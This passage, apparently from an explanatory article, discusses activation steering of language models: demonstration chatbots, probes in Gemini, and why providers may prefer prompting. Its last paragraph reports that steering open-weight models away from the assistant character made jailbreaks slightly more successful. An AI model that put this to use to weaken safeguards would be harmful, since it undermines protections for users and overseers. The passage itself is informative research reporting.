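People outside research have used steered models, but mainly as demonstrations. Anthropic turned its Golden Gate Bridge experiment into a chatbot called Golden Gate Claude, which was not meant as a safeguard. Ramp Labs made a similar model, also not meant as a safeguard, that keeps bringing up expense management. When someone asks it about changes in temperature, it compares them to changes in reimbursement cycles.

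There is no clear public evidence that a major AI company routinely steers a deployed product to make it safer, though a company could do so without announcing it. Google's probes in Gemini only read activations. Meek and colleagues present their work as a step towards controlling production systems.

The published evidence may not persuade a provider to use steering. Apart from the 2024 test on Claude 3 Sonnet, these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion weights, and the leading companies' current models are far more capable. Prompting also matched steering in some comparisons, and a prompt is easier to read, test and undo.

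Steering also requires access to the model's activations. A business that uses a model through a provider's servers can usually write a system prompt, but it can steer the model only if the provider offers a way. Anyone who downloads published weights can steer the model toward the assistant character or away from it. Lu and colleagues found that steering away made jailbreaks slightly more successful.
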